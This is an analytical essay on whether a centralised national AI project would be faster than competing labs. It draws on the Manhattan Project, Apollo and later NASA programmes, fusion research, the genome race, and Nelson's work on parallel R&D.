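Szilard's account fits the record. As late as May 1941 the American reviewers discussed a bomb only in connection with slow neutrons, while the British design depended on fast ones. But Szilard was not a neutral witness, since he had quarrelled with the project's managers. American officials also had another way of learning the same thing, because they had been in touch with the MAUD Committee since the autumn of 1940.

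After 1942 secrecy slowed the project in smaller ways. It kept the project's general priority rating low. Some jobs at the Tennessee plants required special clearance, which worsened a shortage of skilled labour. Managers had to hide the purpose of the work from potential recruits and many suppliers. Gosling weighs these drawbacks and still judges secrecy "a blessing in disguise", because it let Groves ignore peacetime politics. Neither Gosling nor Norris tries to measure the time lost.

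The secrecy also failed against the Soviet Union. Barak, drawing on Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, says that foreign scientists could tell a large project was under way from American physicists' sudden silence in the journals. Spies passed on the technical details, which by Rhodes's estimate saved the Soviet programme about two years.

Compartmentalisation could do more harm in an AI project. If security officers kept the people who design training methods apart from the people who run the training, a merged project would lose much of the benefit of pooling the labs' knowledge. One possible way round this is the approach taken at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer let scientists inside the fence talk fairly freely with one another while the Army concentrated on keeping them away from everyone else. Barak thinks that having so many talented people exchanging ideas in one place was essential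 to the project's success. Aschenbrenner's single secure site would be compatible with this approach, but it would be harder to follow in a project spread over several sites and thousands of staff.

### No private rival to slow down

Wentworth objects that the Manhattan Project replaced no existing effort, and this is the most important reason not to treat the project as evidence about merging AI labs. Private foundations were already paying for uranium research, but their grants covered laboratory experiments, and the project's factories cost about $2 billion. No foundation could have built them, and no company wanted to build factories whose only possible customer was the state.

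The Manhattan Project almost certainly brought the atomic bomb forward. Without it, another government would have built the first bomb, or the United States would have built it later. Barak estimates that the bomb would have come several years later. Britain had the theory but could not spare the resources during the war. German scientists were hardly closer to a weapon in 1945 than in 1939. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, with the help of American secrets.

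The competing university teams that Groves absorbed in 1942, such as those at Berkeley and Chicago, did get much faster under him, and a supporter of centralisation could cite this. But those teams had been short of money, materials and industrial help, and he gave them all three. The leading AI labs would gain from pooling their computing power, but they already have most of the other things Groves provided, including large budgets, industrial partners and access to chips.

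The project under Groves is therefore good evidence that bureaucracy need not stop a government from moving very fast on a large project, but it is weak evidence that a government would be faster than several rich companies already doing the same work.

### A fixed target in wartime

In about 2019, Martin and Halina, two scholars of the history and philosophy of science, argued in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that AI lacked the conditions that had made the bomb project work. By 1942 physicists had half a century of atomic research behind them, and the remaining problem was narrow. An unusual number of the world's experts had fled to the United States from the Nazis. The government set no limit on spending, and fear of Hitler was widespread.

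Martin and Halina converted the Manhattan Project's cost to about $30 billion and found no AI programme anywhere near that. Their finding is now out of date, because Stargate alone plans to spend more than 16 times as much. The comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project still fails, but now because the leading AI developers don't need the state's money.

They wrote that a crash programme would be a gamble because nobody understood the principles of intelligence. That argument now applies to only part of the work. Developers have since built very capable systems without a theory of intelligence, and adding data centres is now rather like building the Tennessee plants. The search for new training methods remains closer to the work of 1940, when the reviewers had no good evidence and the most important idea came from elsewhere.

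Martin and Halina also make the bomb sound a little too easy when they say the project needed very little new nuclear physics. Barak stresses the many unexpected obstacles its scientists met. In 1944, for instance, the Los Alamos staff discovered that plutonium from a reactor would go off too early in the simple gun-type bomb they had planned. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory that summer around implosion, a much harder design in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. He could do this within weeks because he had the authority and some of his staff were already working on implosion.

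The Manhattan Project's fixed goal may be the difference from frontier AI that matters most for pace. Groves needed a bomb that worked, and everyone who watched the test on 16 July 1945 knew he had one. Having a fixed goal let him stop improving designs along the way. In March 1943 he and his contractors froze the design of the electromagnetic plant because there wasn't time to make the improvements they could all see. Frontier AI has no fixed goal of this kind. A national project that froze its methods for two years to meet a deadline might hit its target and still be behind where competing labs would have been, since they would have kept changing their methods.

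A national AI project could give its director a basis for decisions by setting a concrete goal, such as building the system Laye proposes, which would do ten years of AI research in one year. But it would take judgement to say whether a system had reached that goal, and people would argue about the test, whereas the bomb test in New Mexico had a clear result.

The war did at least as much as the goal to free the project from normal procedures. It is why Congress gave up its contract rules, companies worked for a dollar, and thousands of people accepted losing their homes. *Manhattan*, the Army's official history (Jones, 1985), describes what Americans believed was a desperate race with Germany. Germany had no serious bomb programme by then, but the belief had the same effect as a real race would have. Fear of China could in principle have the same effect for AI, but so far it has not, and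 Americans were still voting against data centres in 2026.

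## Does early speed last? Apollo and NASA since

Apollo, the programme that landed astronauts on the Moon, had far fewer exemptions from ordinary oversight than the Manhattan Project. Congress debated its money every year, auditors could examine its accounts, and reporters covered its failures. Senior officials at NASA, the US space agency, spent six months of each year justifying their budget to Congress and the Bureau of the Budget, according to *Searching for Order*, an account of the programme in 1965. Apollo still moved quickly, which suggests that ordinary oversight alone is not enough to make a government project slow.

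Apollo put people on the Moon eight years and two months after President Kennedy proposed the landing on 25 May 1961. When he proposed it, the United States had flown one person in space, on a 15-minute trip that did not reach orbit. Robert Gilruth, who led the engineers responsible for crewed flight, had told Kennedy beforehand that he wasn't sure a landing could be done. He recalled this in NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* (1999), the record of a discussion among Apollo's managers.

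| Fiscal year | NASA's budget | Events in the calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | $1.0 billion | Kennedy proposes the landing |
| 1962 | $1.8 billion | NASA chooses its route to the Moon |
| 1963 | $3.7 billion | George Mueller orders tests of the whole rocket at once |
| 1964 | $5.1 billion | Samuel Phillips becomes programme director |
| 1965 | $5.2 billion | Phillips's team reviews the capsule's builder |
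| 1966 | $5.2 billion | Uncrewed Apollo capsules fly |
| 1967 | $5.0 billion | Fire kills three astronauts; the Saturn V rocket first flies |
| 1968 | $4.6 billion | First crewed Apollo flight; Apollo 8 orbits the Moon |
| 1969 | $4.0 billion | Apollo 11 lands on 20 July |

NASA's own staff grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in the mid-1960s, and its contractors' workforce grew from under 40,000 to more than 370,000. Apollo alone received $2.2 billion in 1964, according to *Chariots for Apollo*. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* puts the direct research and development cost from 1960 to 1973 at $20.6 billion. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the cost of the whole lunar effort at $338 billion in today's dollars.

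The government did give Apollo some special treatment. In April 1962 Kennedy granted it the DX rating, the same top priority for supplies that the US-China commission wants for AI. Congress also feared the Soviet Union, whose successes in space were plain to see. But Apollo's funding peaked four years before the landing, and Congress was cutting the budget before the most difficult flights had taken place.

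### A year's argument about the route

NASA spent much of the first year arguing about how to reach the Moon. It could land a whole spacecraft there with one rocket far bigger than any yet built, or launch the pieces separately and join them in orbit round the Earth. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley laboratory, wanted to leave the main ship in orbit round the Moon while two astronauts went down in a small lander. The fuel and heat shield for the journey home would stay in orbit, which saved so much weight that a single Saturn V could carry everything.

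Many managers thought this too dangerous, because a crew that failed to rejoin the main ship would die there. In November 1961 Houbolt bypassed them and wrote to Robert Seamans, who ran the agency day to day. In July 1962, almost 14 months after Kennedy's speech, NASA announced that it had adopted Houbolt's plan. Kennedy's science adviser kept opposing it into the autumn. Owen Morris, who later managed the lander, remembered the choice as taking almost two years.

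A director with Groves's powers would have chosen a route to the Moon sooner, but in the summer of 1961 he would probably have chosen a different one from Houbolt's. Houbolt's plan survived because NASA's laboratories had their own engineers and could disagree, much as the Navy's separate budget allowed Abelson's uranium work to continue. The delay did less harm than it might have, because every route needed a command module, the capsule that would carry the crew out and back, and NASA ordered it before choosing a route. But the early capsules could not dock with a lander, so the builder had to produce a second version.

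### Testing everything at once

George Mueller took over NASA's human spaceflight programme in September 1963, and two engineers there told him that the chance of landing on the Moon before 1970 was about one in ten. NASA then planned to test the Saturn V one stage at a time, flying the first stage under dummy upper stages, then adding a live second stage, and so on, using up a rocket each time. Mueller had worked on missiles for the Air Force, which had begun to test all the stages together. On 29 October he told his managers that Apollo would do the same, and two days later he sent out the new schedule.

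Wernher von Braun's rocket engineers had learned from years of explosions to change one thing at a time, and they took their objections to Seamans. George Mueller said in Air & Space's *A&S Interview* that Seamans heard them out and then told them they had better talk to George.

The first Saturn V flew complete in November 1967, and the flight succeeded. The third carried a crew round the Moon, and the sixth launched Apollo 11. According to a note published with Mueller's memo, *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (1963), his decision saved at least several months. Von Braun came to agree with him, and wrote in 1969 that the landing could not have happened that year without that decision (quoted in *Original Apollo Saturn V Test Program*).

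The drawback of testing everything together is that engineers may not know which of many new parts caused a failure. In April 1968, the second Saturn V shook badly and lost two engines in flight. Phillips thought his engineers understood why. According to NASA, he recommended on 24 April putting a crew on the next rocket instead of flying another uncrewed test, and the agency's administrator, James Webb, agreed three days later on condition that the engineers could fix the faults.

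That summer the lander was running late, and George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, suggested sending the crew round the Moon without it. Webb feared that this would put the whole programme at risk. Landis recounts in *50 Years After the Eagle Landed* that Phillips and Webb's deputy, Thomas Paine, persuaded him to allow it if the previous flight went well. Apollo 8 left in December. Very few officials had to agree to these decisions, even though lives depended on them and the world was watching the programme.

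### Checks that saved time

Mueller cut tests from the schedule, but he and Phillips also added many procedures. Most of these came from the missile programmes of the 1950s, where the Air Force had removed one kind of bureaucracy and then built up another.

In 1955 General Bernard Schriever, who was developing the first intercontinental missiles, showed his superiors that a test site needed 38 approvals or concurrences within the Air Force and the Defense Department. The defense secretary replaced these with a single committee that reviewed one plan a year. By 1958 the lead time for industrial facilities had fallen from 251 days to 43, according to Johnson's *The Secret of Apollo*. Schriever managed this in peacetime, while Congress asked detailed questions.

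His missiles then failed more than half the time. Vibration broke joints, and parts from different companies interfered with one another. Engineers responded by inspecting and testing every component and by documenting and controlling design changes. Johnson calls the result "a bureaucracy for innovation" and says rocket builders learned that spending more to get rockets right cost less than letting them fail.

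Extra checks can shorten a project, as an invented example shows. Suppose a rocket has 100 places where one company's part meets another's, and each join has a 99% chance of working. All 100 work only 37% of the time. If careful checking raises the chance for each join to 99.9%, all 100 work 90% of the time. If each attempt takes four months and has the same odds, the first success comes after an average of about 11 months without the checks and four and a half with them, not counting the time spent checking. Even if the checking took six months, the project would finish slightly sooner on average.

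In the 1960s, European governments set up an organisation called ELDO to build a joint rocket, with a British first stage, a French second and a German third. Its central office could neither sign contracts nor direct the engineering, and members held back technical data from one another. When the German and Italian teams first put their sections together, the connecting rings had different diameters. Every flight that combined stages failed, and problems where the parts joined caused all but one of the failures. An international AI project that divided work among its members in this way would risk similar failures.

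Phillips, who had run the Air Force's Minuteman missile programme, found excellent engineers at NASA with "almost no management capability". The capsule contract for Mercury, the first American programme to put people in space, had grown from $19 million to $143 million. Phillips asked for officers to fill 55 posts. They brought in configuration control, under which nobody could change a design until someone had worked out how the change would affect the rest of the machine, the schedule and the cost.

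In *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, Low describes how this worked on the spacecraft. A board met every Friday at noon and often continued until late at night. Its members included the chief engineer, the head of flight operations, the head of the astronauts, and managers from the two main contractors. Between June 1967 and July 1969 it held 90 meetings, considered 1,697 changes and approved 1,341, or about four in five. Low made every decision himself, usually on the spot, in front of the people who liked it least.

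This was an approval process, but everyone with a reason to object was in the same room, so a change did not have to wait for each office to review it in turn. An AI project could review its largest training runs in the same way, though such reviews would seldom be worth the time for small experiments.

### The fire

In late 1965 Phillips took nearly 100 experts to North American Aviation, which was building the command module and was behind schedule. Their report criticised almost every part of the company's management. Landis says performance improved substantially afterwards. NASA was finishing another audit of the company when, on 27 January 1967, a fire in a capsule killed Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad.

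Investigators blamed faulty wiring, a cabin full of pure oxygen and a hatch the crew could not open quickly. The reviews had looked mainly at how the company was run, and NASA itself had underestimated the danger of the oxygen, so more management review would not necessarily have saved the crew.

The accident also brought the political trouble that officials fear. Someone leaked Phillips's report, and Senator Walter Mondale used it against NASA in hearings. According to the U.S. Space Force, Webb had made matters worse by telling Congress that he didn't know the report existed. But NASA's own board of inquiry finished in about ten weeks, and Congress let the agency carry on. Low's team replaced the hatch, rewired the capsule, removed much of the flammable material and changed the cabin air used on the launch pad to 60% oxygen.

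The next crewed flight, Apollo 7, launched in October 1968, almost 21 months after the fire. The Moon landing was delayed by less than that, because uncrewed Saturn V flights continued and the lander was not ready to carry astronauts until March 1969. Still, no other American team could fly to the Moon while NASA rebuilt its capsule. When OpenAI shelved a model that had failed its safety tests in 2026, other labs could keep working. If a centralised project had to pause, no other team in the country could continue the work.

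### After the landing

Mueller and Phillips both left NASA in 1969. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the agency brought Phillips back to examine its management, and he found that the discipline he had introduced had eroded. Dominic Cummings, a British political strategist, argues in *On the referendum #31* that NASA became a normal organisation after Mueller left. He reports that Mueller, late in life, thought Apollo would be impossible under modern procurement law except as a secret programme. Cummings is a fierce critic of government purchasing and the remark is second-hand, but Congress did add to the purchasing rules after Apollo.

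The clearest sign of decline is the rocket that Congress ordered in October 2010, which became the Space Launch System (SLS). President Obama had proposed cancelling the previous Moon programme, and senators from states with space factories wanted to keep the work. Their law set the weight the rocket had to lift and required NASA to use existing contracts, staff and space shuttle hardware wherever practicable. Congress wanted the rocket ready by the end of 2016.

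SLS first flew on 16 November 2022, 12 years after the law. Its main engines had already flown on the shuttle, and its boosters were longer versions of the shuttle's. The Saturn V took less than six years from approval to first flight, although work on its engines had begun earlier.

NASA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, told Congress in March 2022 that each of the first four Artemis missions would cost about $4.1 billion to launch. In August 2024 the same office reported that the expected cost of a more powerful upper stage, which Boeing was building, had risen from $962 million to almost $2.8 billion, and that delivery had slipped from 2021 to 2027. The inspectors also found that Boeing had too few trained workers at the factory. They recommended fining the company, but NASA declined. Qian and Xu's theory of soft budgets predicts something like this, since Boeing had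 little reason to think the government would stop paying.

### Who pays for a delay

Boeing worked under a cost-plus contract, in which the government pays a company's allowable costs and adds a fee. In a fixed-price contract, the two sides agree the price beforehand and the company bears any extra cost. Suppose a company expects to spend $1 billion building a rocket stage and make $80 million in profit, but a year's delay adds $200 million in wages and rent. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays the extra $200 million, and the company still earns its $80 million and has another year of work for its staff. Under a fixed price of $1.08 billion, the company loses $120 million.

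The history of cost-plus contracts suggests that they did not make NASA slow. Before the Second World War the Army bought aircraft at fixed prices and developed them at what Johnson calls a leisurely pace. Six officers and a few secretaries could oversee six bomber projects, because a manufacturer that bid too low lost its own money. In 1940 Congress allowed cost-plus contracts to get aircraft factories producing quickly, and in 1947 it let the military keep using negotiated contracts in peacetime. Companies then became willing to take on work that might fail. The government needed many more officials to watch the spending, but Johnson thinks innovation became both faster and more expensive.

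Apollo also relied on cost-plus contracts, which suit a customer that is in a hurry and doesn't yet know exactly what it wants. By 2010 Congress was not in much of a hurry, and a contract that pays for every month of work gives the company no strong reason to finish.

### What NASA's comparison measured

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, first launched its Falcon 9 in June 2010, four months before Congress ordered SLS. Musk said in *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk* that the company developed the rocket from scratch and launched it in four and a half years for just over $300 million. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) used a standard cost model to estimate what the same rocket would have cost if developed in other ways.

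| Estimate for developing Falcon 9 | Contract assumed | Cost in 2010 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, NASA's usual methods | Cost-plus | $3,977 million |
| First estimate, more commercial methods | Cost-plus | $1,695 million |
| Revised after a visit to SpaceX | Cost-plus | $1,383 million |
| Revised after a visit to SpaceX | Fixed-price | $443 million |

The revised figures are a fairer comparison than the first figure, which people often quote as proof that NASA would have spent ten times as much. By the time of the revision, NASA had learned that SpaceX was reusing more existing hardware than NASA had assumed. The revised figures still differ by a factor of three. About half of that gap is because the cost-plus estimate includes $483 million for the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for surprises, which the fixed-price estimate leaves out.

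The rest comes largely from the analysts' assumptions. They assumed no oversight, stable requirements, an efficient team and lean management for the fixed-price version, and the opposite for the cost-plus version. So the exercise shows how much bureaucracy raises costs in NASA's own model, which is based on earlier projects, but doesn't independently prove that bureaucracy was to blame. NASA said it had not analysed the differences in detail. The estimates also leave out schedules, so they aren't direct evidence about speed.

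The two rockets' schedules are also hard to compare because larger rockets take longer to develop, and SLS has almost nine million pounds of thrust while Falcon 9 had roughly one million. SpaceX's larger rocket, Falcon Heavy, flew in 2018, about five years later than Musk had first said but still less than seven years after he announced it.

### Two companies with the same kind of contract

NASA's commercial crew programme is a better test, because NASA bought the same service from two companies at fixed prices. In 2014 it agreed to pay Boeing $4.2 billion and SpaceX $2.6 billion to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, and hoped for flights by 2017. SpaceX first flew a crew in May 2020. Boeing first flew one in June 2024, but its capsule's thrusters malfunctioned, so NASA brought the capsule back empty and had SpaceX bring the two astronauts home.

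Boeing was slow despite its fixed-price contract, but the contract meant that its shareholders paid for much of the delay. NASA had also hired a second company, so it had another way to reach the station. If NASA had chosen only Boeing, the established firm, it might have kept buying seats on Russian rockets until at least 2024, as it had since the shuttle retired in 2011.

The government caused some of SpaceX's three-year delay. Between 2011 and 2013, Congress gave the programme less than half of what NASA asked for, while funding SLS generously. In 2016 the inspector general judged that technical problems had become the main cause of delay, but also criticised NASA for taking too long to review the companies' reports on safety hazards.

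Defenders of NASA reply that SpaceX could not have done any of this alone. Between 2006 and 2011, NASA paid the company $396 million towards its rocket and cargo capsule, while SpaceX and its investors put in $454 million, according to Zapata's *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*. In December 2008, when SpaceX was almost out of money, NASA awarded it a $1.6 billion contract to deliver cargo. The capsule's heat shield uses a material that NASA invented, and SpaceX's engines draw on a design from the Apollo lander.

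The reply is right about the debt, which is a good argument for public research and public customers but not for a single state project. NASA's approach was closer to Operation Warp Speed than to Apollo. It told SpaceX what it needed and let the company decide how to build it. It also dropped another company, Rocketplane Kistler, after it failed to raise its share of the money.

### Why NASA slowed down

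NASA's smaller budget explains why nobody has returned to the Moon on Apollo's timetable. The agency took more than 4% of federal spending at its peak in the 1960s and takes less than 0.5% now. Money is usually the first explanation NASA's defenders give, but it is less convincing for the slow development of SLS, which had cost more than $20 billion by its first flight and which Congress often funded above the president's request. The timing of the spending may have mattered more than the total. Apollo's budget rose steeply while engineers were designing and testing, whereas SLS received roughly similar amounts each year, and flat funding tends to lengthen a project.

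Presidents also kept changing NASA's destination. In 2004 George W. Bush called for a Moon landing by 2020, Obama chose an asteroid instead, and Trump switched back to the Moon. Each change wasted work on spacecraft and plans. But Congress protected the SLS rocket, and its basic design stayed much the same from 2011.

Safety rules have grown since the 1960s, especially after NASA lost the shuttles Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. NASA would probably not send a crew round the Moon today on a rocket that had flown twice and nearly failed the second time. Yet SpaceX also had to satisfy NASA's modern rules, and it carried astronauts two and a half years before SLS first flew.

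The interests of contractors and their home states explain more of what happened to SLS. They explain why Congress specified the rocket's parts in law before engineers had chosen them, why the budget survived every delay, and why officials were reluctant to fine Boeing. According to The Space Review, SLS and its companion projects "had strong defenders in Congress", and sceptics mostly avoided attacking them. However, Apollo had contractors in as many districts. In the 1960s those interests favoured meeting the deadline, because the work would bring credit only if the US landed before the Soviets. Once that race was over, a slow programme served the same districts as well as a fast one.

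Fading urgency therefore doesn't seem a complete explanation to either camp, but it fits the timing best. NASA kept its engineers, contractors and form of government control, but no longer had the deadline. Competition from China did not quickly restore the urgency. China said in 2023 that it would put astronauts on the Moon by 2030, but in February 2026, more than three years after the first SLS flight, the second rocket was back in its assembly building with a helium fault. Byrne (2026) reported that Apollo launches had come five months apart on average.

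That month NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, began to change the Artemis programme. He cancelled the delayed upper stage, standardised the rocket and set a target of one launch every ten months. SpaceQ quoted him as saying of the rockets, "We don't want to turn every one of them into a work of art". He also planned to turn some contractors' staff into federal employees, so he evidently didn't think the problem was too many civil servants.

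NASASpaceflight (2026) reports that Isaacman described his plan as a return to the methods of 1969. In one respect, though, it reverses Mueller's approach. The third Artemis mission was going to land on the Moon with a new lander and new spacesuits. It will now test them in Earth orbit, and the landing moves to the fourth mission, in 2028 at the earliest, according to CSIS's *What Comes Next for Artemis?*. NASA has to try many new things on each flight if its rocket flies only every three years, so it can take smaller steps only if it launches more often.

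For the lander, NASA is paying both SpaceX and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin, and will not choose between them until tests show which is better (CBS News, *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*, 2026). On 23 October 2026 NASA published its plan for the test flight, which is due in 2027, but it had not yet announced a firm launch date (Wall, *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*, 2026).

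## What is lost when several efforts become one?

NASA is paying for two Moon landers, which protects it against choosing the wrong one. A centralised AI project might give up that protection even if it had no bureaucracy, because a single decision-maker can choose the wrong method and stop work on the right one. This risk is separate from the delay caused by paperwork, which slows work on whatever method the project has chosen.

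Choosing the wrong method can easily delay a project more than paperwork does. Suppose the right method takes 24 months, or 30 with forms and approvals. A director without that paperwork might try another method first, learn after 18 months that it is a dead end, and then start on the right one, finishing after 42 months. If two teams had each tried one method from the start, the project would have taken 24 months, at greater expense.

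Paperwork and a director's bad choice of method need different remedies. Exempting a project from federal purchasing rules reduces paperwork but doesn't improve the director's choice. Paying for several teams protects against a bad choice, but someone then has to divide the money and judge the results, which may add paperwork.

### Why it can pay to do a job twice

Richard Nelson, an economist at RAND, worked out when a developer should pay for several routes to one goal. If three independent routes each have a 40% chance of success, all three fail 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Backing all three therefore gives a 78% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 40% for backing only one.

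Pursuing several routes at once may add little or nothing to the overall cost. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) gives an example from Nelson's 1961 article about developing a fighter aircraft. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The tests have a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and, if any of them is good, finish that one.

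| Prototypes built at once | Chance of at least one good design | Expected total cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| 2 | 64% | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| 3 | 78% | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| 4 | 87% | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |

The second prototype more than pays for itself, because it makes a poor, expensive design less likely. The third adds $2.8 million in cost and saves about four months. Nelson assumed the Air Force would pay $1 million to save a month, which made three prototypes the best number. He warned against "damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

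Scherer noticed that Nelson had left out a cheaper plan, which is to build one prototype and start another only if the first turns out badly. With up to three attempts, this plan costs $80.4 million on average but takes almost 66 months. Parallel development is therefore mainly a way to finish sooner, and Scherer found that a developer should pursue more routes at once when the result is worth more. He also found that trying routes one after another becomes more attractive when researchers learn from each failure.

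Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) makes an earlier version of the argument. It recommends parallel projects most strongly when the advance is large, nobody knows which route is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. The search for new AI training methods meets all three conditions, the last because a team can often test an idea on a small model first. But a training run that occupies most of a country's chips is not a cheap prototype, so even a director who agreed with Nelson would not want three at once.

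The 78% figure also requires that the routes fail for different reasons. Suppose all three depend on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each route has an 80% chance of success, and if it is wrong, they all fail. Each route still has a 40% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 50%. Several AI labs that share their basic assumptions would therefore give a country much less protection against failure than the same number of labs with different assumptions.

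Splitting a fixed budget three ways would also weaken each attempt. But if a single route with the whole budget has a 40% chance of success, backing three independent routes is still more likely to produce at least one success, unless the split cuts each route's chance to below about 16%.

### Did one big idea slow fusion?

John Wentworth cites fusion research, which tries to get energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as an example of a field that slowed after it centralised. In his account, there were many fusion projects in the 1960s and people were learning quickly. Then supporters of the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold extremely hot gas, argued for building one very large machine instead of many small ones. They had scaling laws, formulas that predicted how performance would improve with size, and they won most of the government's money for about half a century.

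Another commenter replied that fusion was too hard in the 1960s. He or she argued that the field centralised because the problem was difficult, and that the recent boom in fusion companies came from better magnets, electronics and manufacturing. Wentworth answered that the new companies had accepted the case for the tokamak and noticed that new materials made it cheap enough for private investors. He thinks much better designs that don't need to be so large probably exist, and that nobody found them because most research on alternatives stopped.

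The early history fits neither account perfectly. Physicists turned to the tokamak because it worked better than its rivals. In 1968 Soviet researchers reported far better results from a tokamak than anyone else had achieved, and the next year a British team took its own instruments to Moscow and confirmed the results. Princeton's main machine was then a stellarator, which also holds the gas in a ring but uses twisted external magnets. After the British confirmation, Princeton converted it into a tokamak.

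The US government's fusion budget rose about tenfold during the 1970s, so at first the government could afford both tokamaks and alternatives to them. One alternative, a machine at Livermore in California, held the gas in a long tube with strong magnetic fields at the ends. Livermore finished it in February 1986 for $372 million. The government closed it the next day, before anyone had run an experiment on it, because the fusion budget was shrinking.

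Congress cut the magnetic fusion programme by about a third in a single year, and by 1996 federal spending on it was less than half its early-1980s level in real terms. Funding therefore fell during the same period that research concentrated on tokamaks, and it is hard to say which did more to slow the field. Progress continued after tokamaks became the dominant design. Princeton's large tokamak produced about 10 megawatts of fusion power in 1994, and a European one produced 16 megawatts in 1997, roughly two-thirds of the power used to heat the gas.

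Wentworth's account fits the following decades better. Much of the field waited for ITER, a huge international tokamak in France. Its members signed the agreement to build it in 2006, and in 2024 its managers put off the start of research until 2034. The American contribution to ITER left less money for smaller projects at home. In 2016, the Department of Energy stopped funding one of these, a compact tokamak at MIT with unusually strong magnets. Two years later, members of the MIT group helped found Commonwealth Fusion Systems, now one of the best-funded private fusion companies.

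That company's history also supports the reply about magnets. In a 2021 test, its large magnet made from a new superconducting tape reached a field of 20 tesla. The power a tokamak can produce per unit of volume rises with roughly the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field lets a much smaller machine produce the same power. Nobody could have bought enough of that tape in 1986, whichever designs the government had chosen to fund.

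Wentworth was only partly right about the other companies. Helion and TAE make the hot gas carry currents that produce much of the magnetic field holding it in place. Zap Energy sends a current down a column of gas so that the gas squeezes itself, and Type One Energy is working on stellarators. By the end of 2025 none of these companies had got more energy out of a fusion machine than it put in. If any of them succeeded, that would be good evidence that governments had neglected a workable route for decades.

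Japan and Germany kept large stellarator programmes going, and their machines have performed well but have not clearly beaten the best tokamaks. This is slight evidence against Wentworth's belief in a far better design, though he had in mind undiscovered designs, which nobody can test.

Livermore's laser programme is better evidence for having more than one funder. The nuclear weapons programme paid for the work from its own budget, much as the Navy had paid for Philip Abelson's uranium research. In December 2022 Livermore's lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules of energy to a pellet of fuel, which released 3.15 megajoules. It was the first time a laboratory had got more fusion energy out of its fuel than it put in, although the lasers drew far more electricity than the fuel released. Fusion's history shows fairly well that a field with one main funder narrows when money is short, but it doesn't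 show how many years of delay this caused.

### A rival in the race for the human genome

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded consortium of laboratories in several countries, set out in 1990 to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA by 2005. It had the task largely to itself until 1998, as Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone* recounts. In May of that year, the geneticist Craig Venter announced that a new company, later named Celera Genomics, would do most of the job in three years.

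Scientists on the public project said this wasn't a race. They expected the company to produce at best a rough draft with many holes, according to Smaglik's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*. But Time's *Racing to Map Our DNA* reported that the project's leaders spent that summer rethinking the schedule. In the autumn they announced a new one that included a rough draft of their own.

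| Public project's timetable | Working draft | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Before Celera | None planned | 2005 |
| Autumn 1998 | December 2001 | 2003 |
| Spring 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 |
| What happened | June 2000 | April 2003 |

The project's leaders attributed the second change to lessons from a three-year pilot phase. In The Scientist's *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'*, Francis Collins, who led the American part of the project, cited economies of scale. Progress Educational Trust's *Human genome project ahead of schedule* reports that some researchers thought competition had also contributed. The pilot phase is a weaker explanation for the first change, which the leaders announced before that phase ended and only a few months after Venter's news.

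Celera used a method that the public project had rejected. The public laboratories first worked out where long pieces of DNA belonged, then read each piece. Celera broke up the whole genome at once, read millions of short fragments and used computers to join them where they overlapped. James Weber and Eugene Myers had proposed this method for the public project in the mid-1990s. Leading scientists there objected that computers would misplace fragments because human DNA is so repetitive. Myers then joined Celera and tried the method there.

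But Celera had help from the public project, whose data it could download and add to its own. The public project required its laboratories to release data quickly, before publishing papers about them. According to the *Human Genome Project Timeline* from NHGRI, the American institute that Collins directed, this rule changed practice across the field. Several leaders of the public project later argued that Celera could not have assembled its genome without the public data, which Celera's scientists disputed.

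In return, Celera gave the public project a reason to hurry and tested the method the project had rejected. Both sides also relied on fast new sequencing machines made by Celera's parent company, which was willing to sell them to its subsidiary's rival.

On 26 June 2000 the two sides announced their drafts together at the White House. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Reach Milestone in Mapping of Human Genome* called it a "dead heat". The tie was partly a political arrangement. The White House had pressed them to settle their differences before a presidential election, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*, so the date is a poor guide to which side was faster.

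The genome race is better evidence than fusion that a sole project can have slack that nobody notices until a competitor appears. The public project finished two years ahead of its original date, and WHYY's *25 years later* credits the competition with driving the work forward. Competition from Celera probably saved two years at most, since the sequencing machines were improving anyway. The race also depended on one side giving its data away. AI labs keep their best training methods secret, so a race between them wastes more effort than the genome race did.

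### Two governments bet on thinking machines

In the 1980s Japan and the United States each generously funded a large programme to build intelligent computers. Both programmes made technical bets that look poor today.

| | Fifth Generation project | Strategic Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Country and years | Japan, 1982–1992 | United States, 1983–1993 |
| Cost | ¥54 billion, or about $417 million | $1.0 billion |
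| Goal | Computers that reason from stored knowledge | Machines that can see, hear, speak and think |
| Main technical bets | Logic programming on special parallel computers | Expert systems, computer vision and parallel computers |
| Results | Working machines and software that few people used | Useful separate technologies, but no general machine intelligence |

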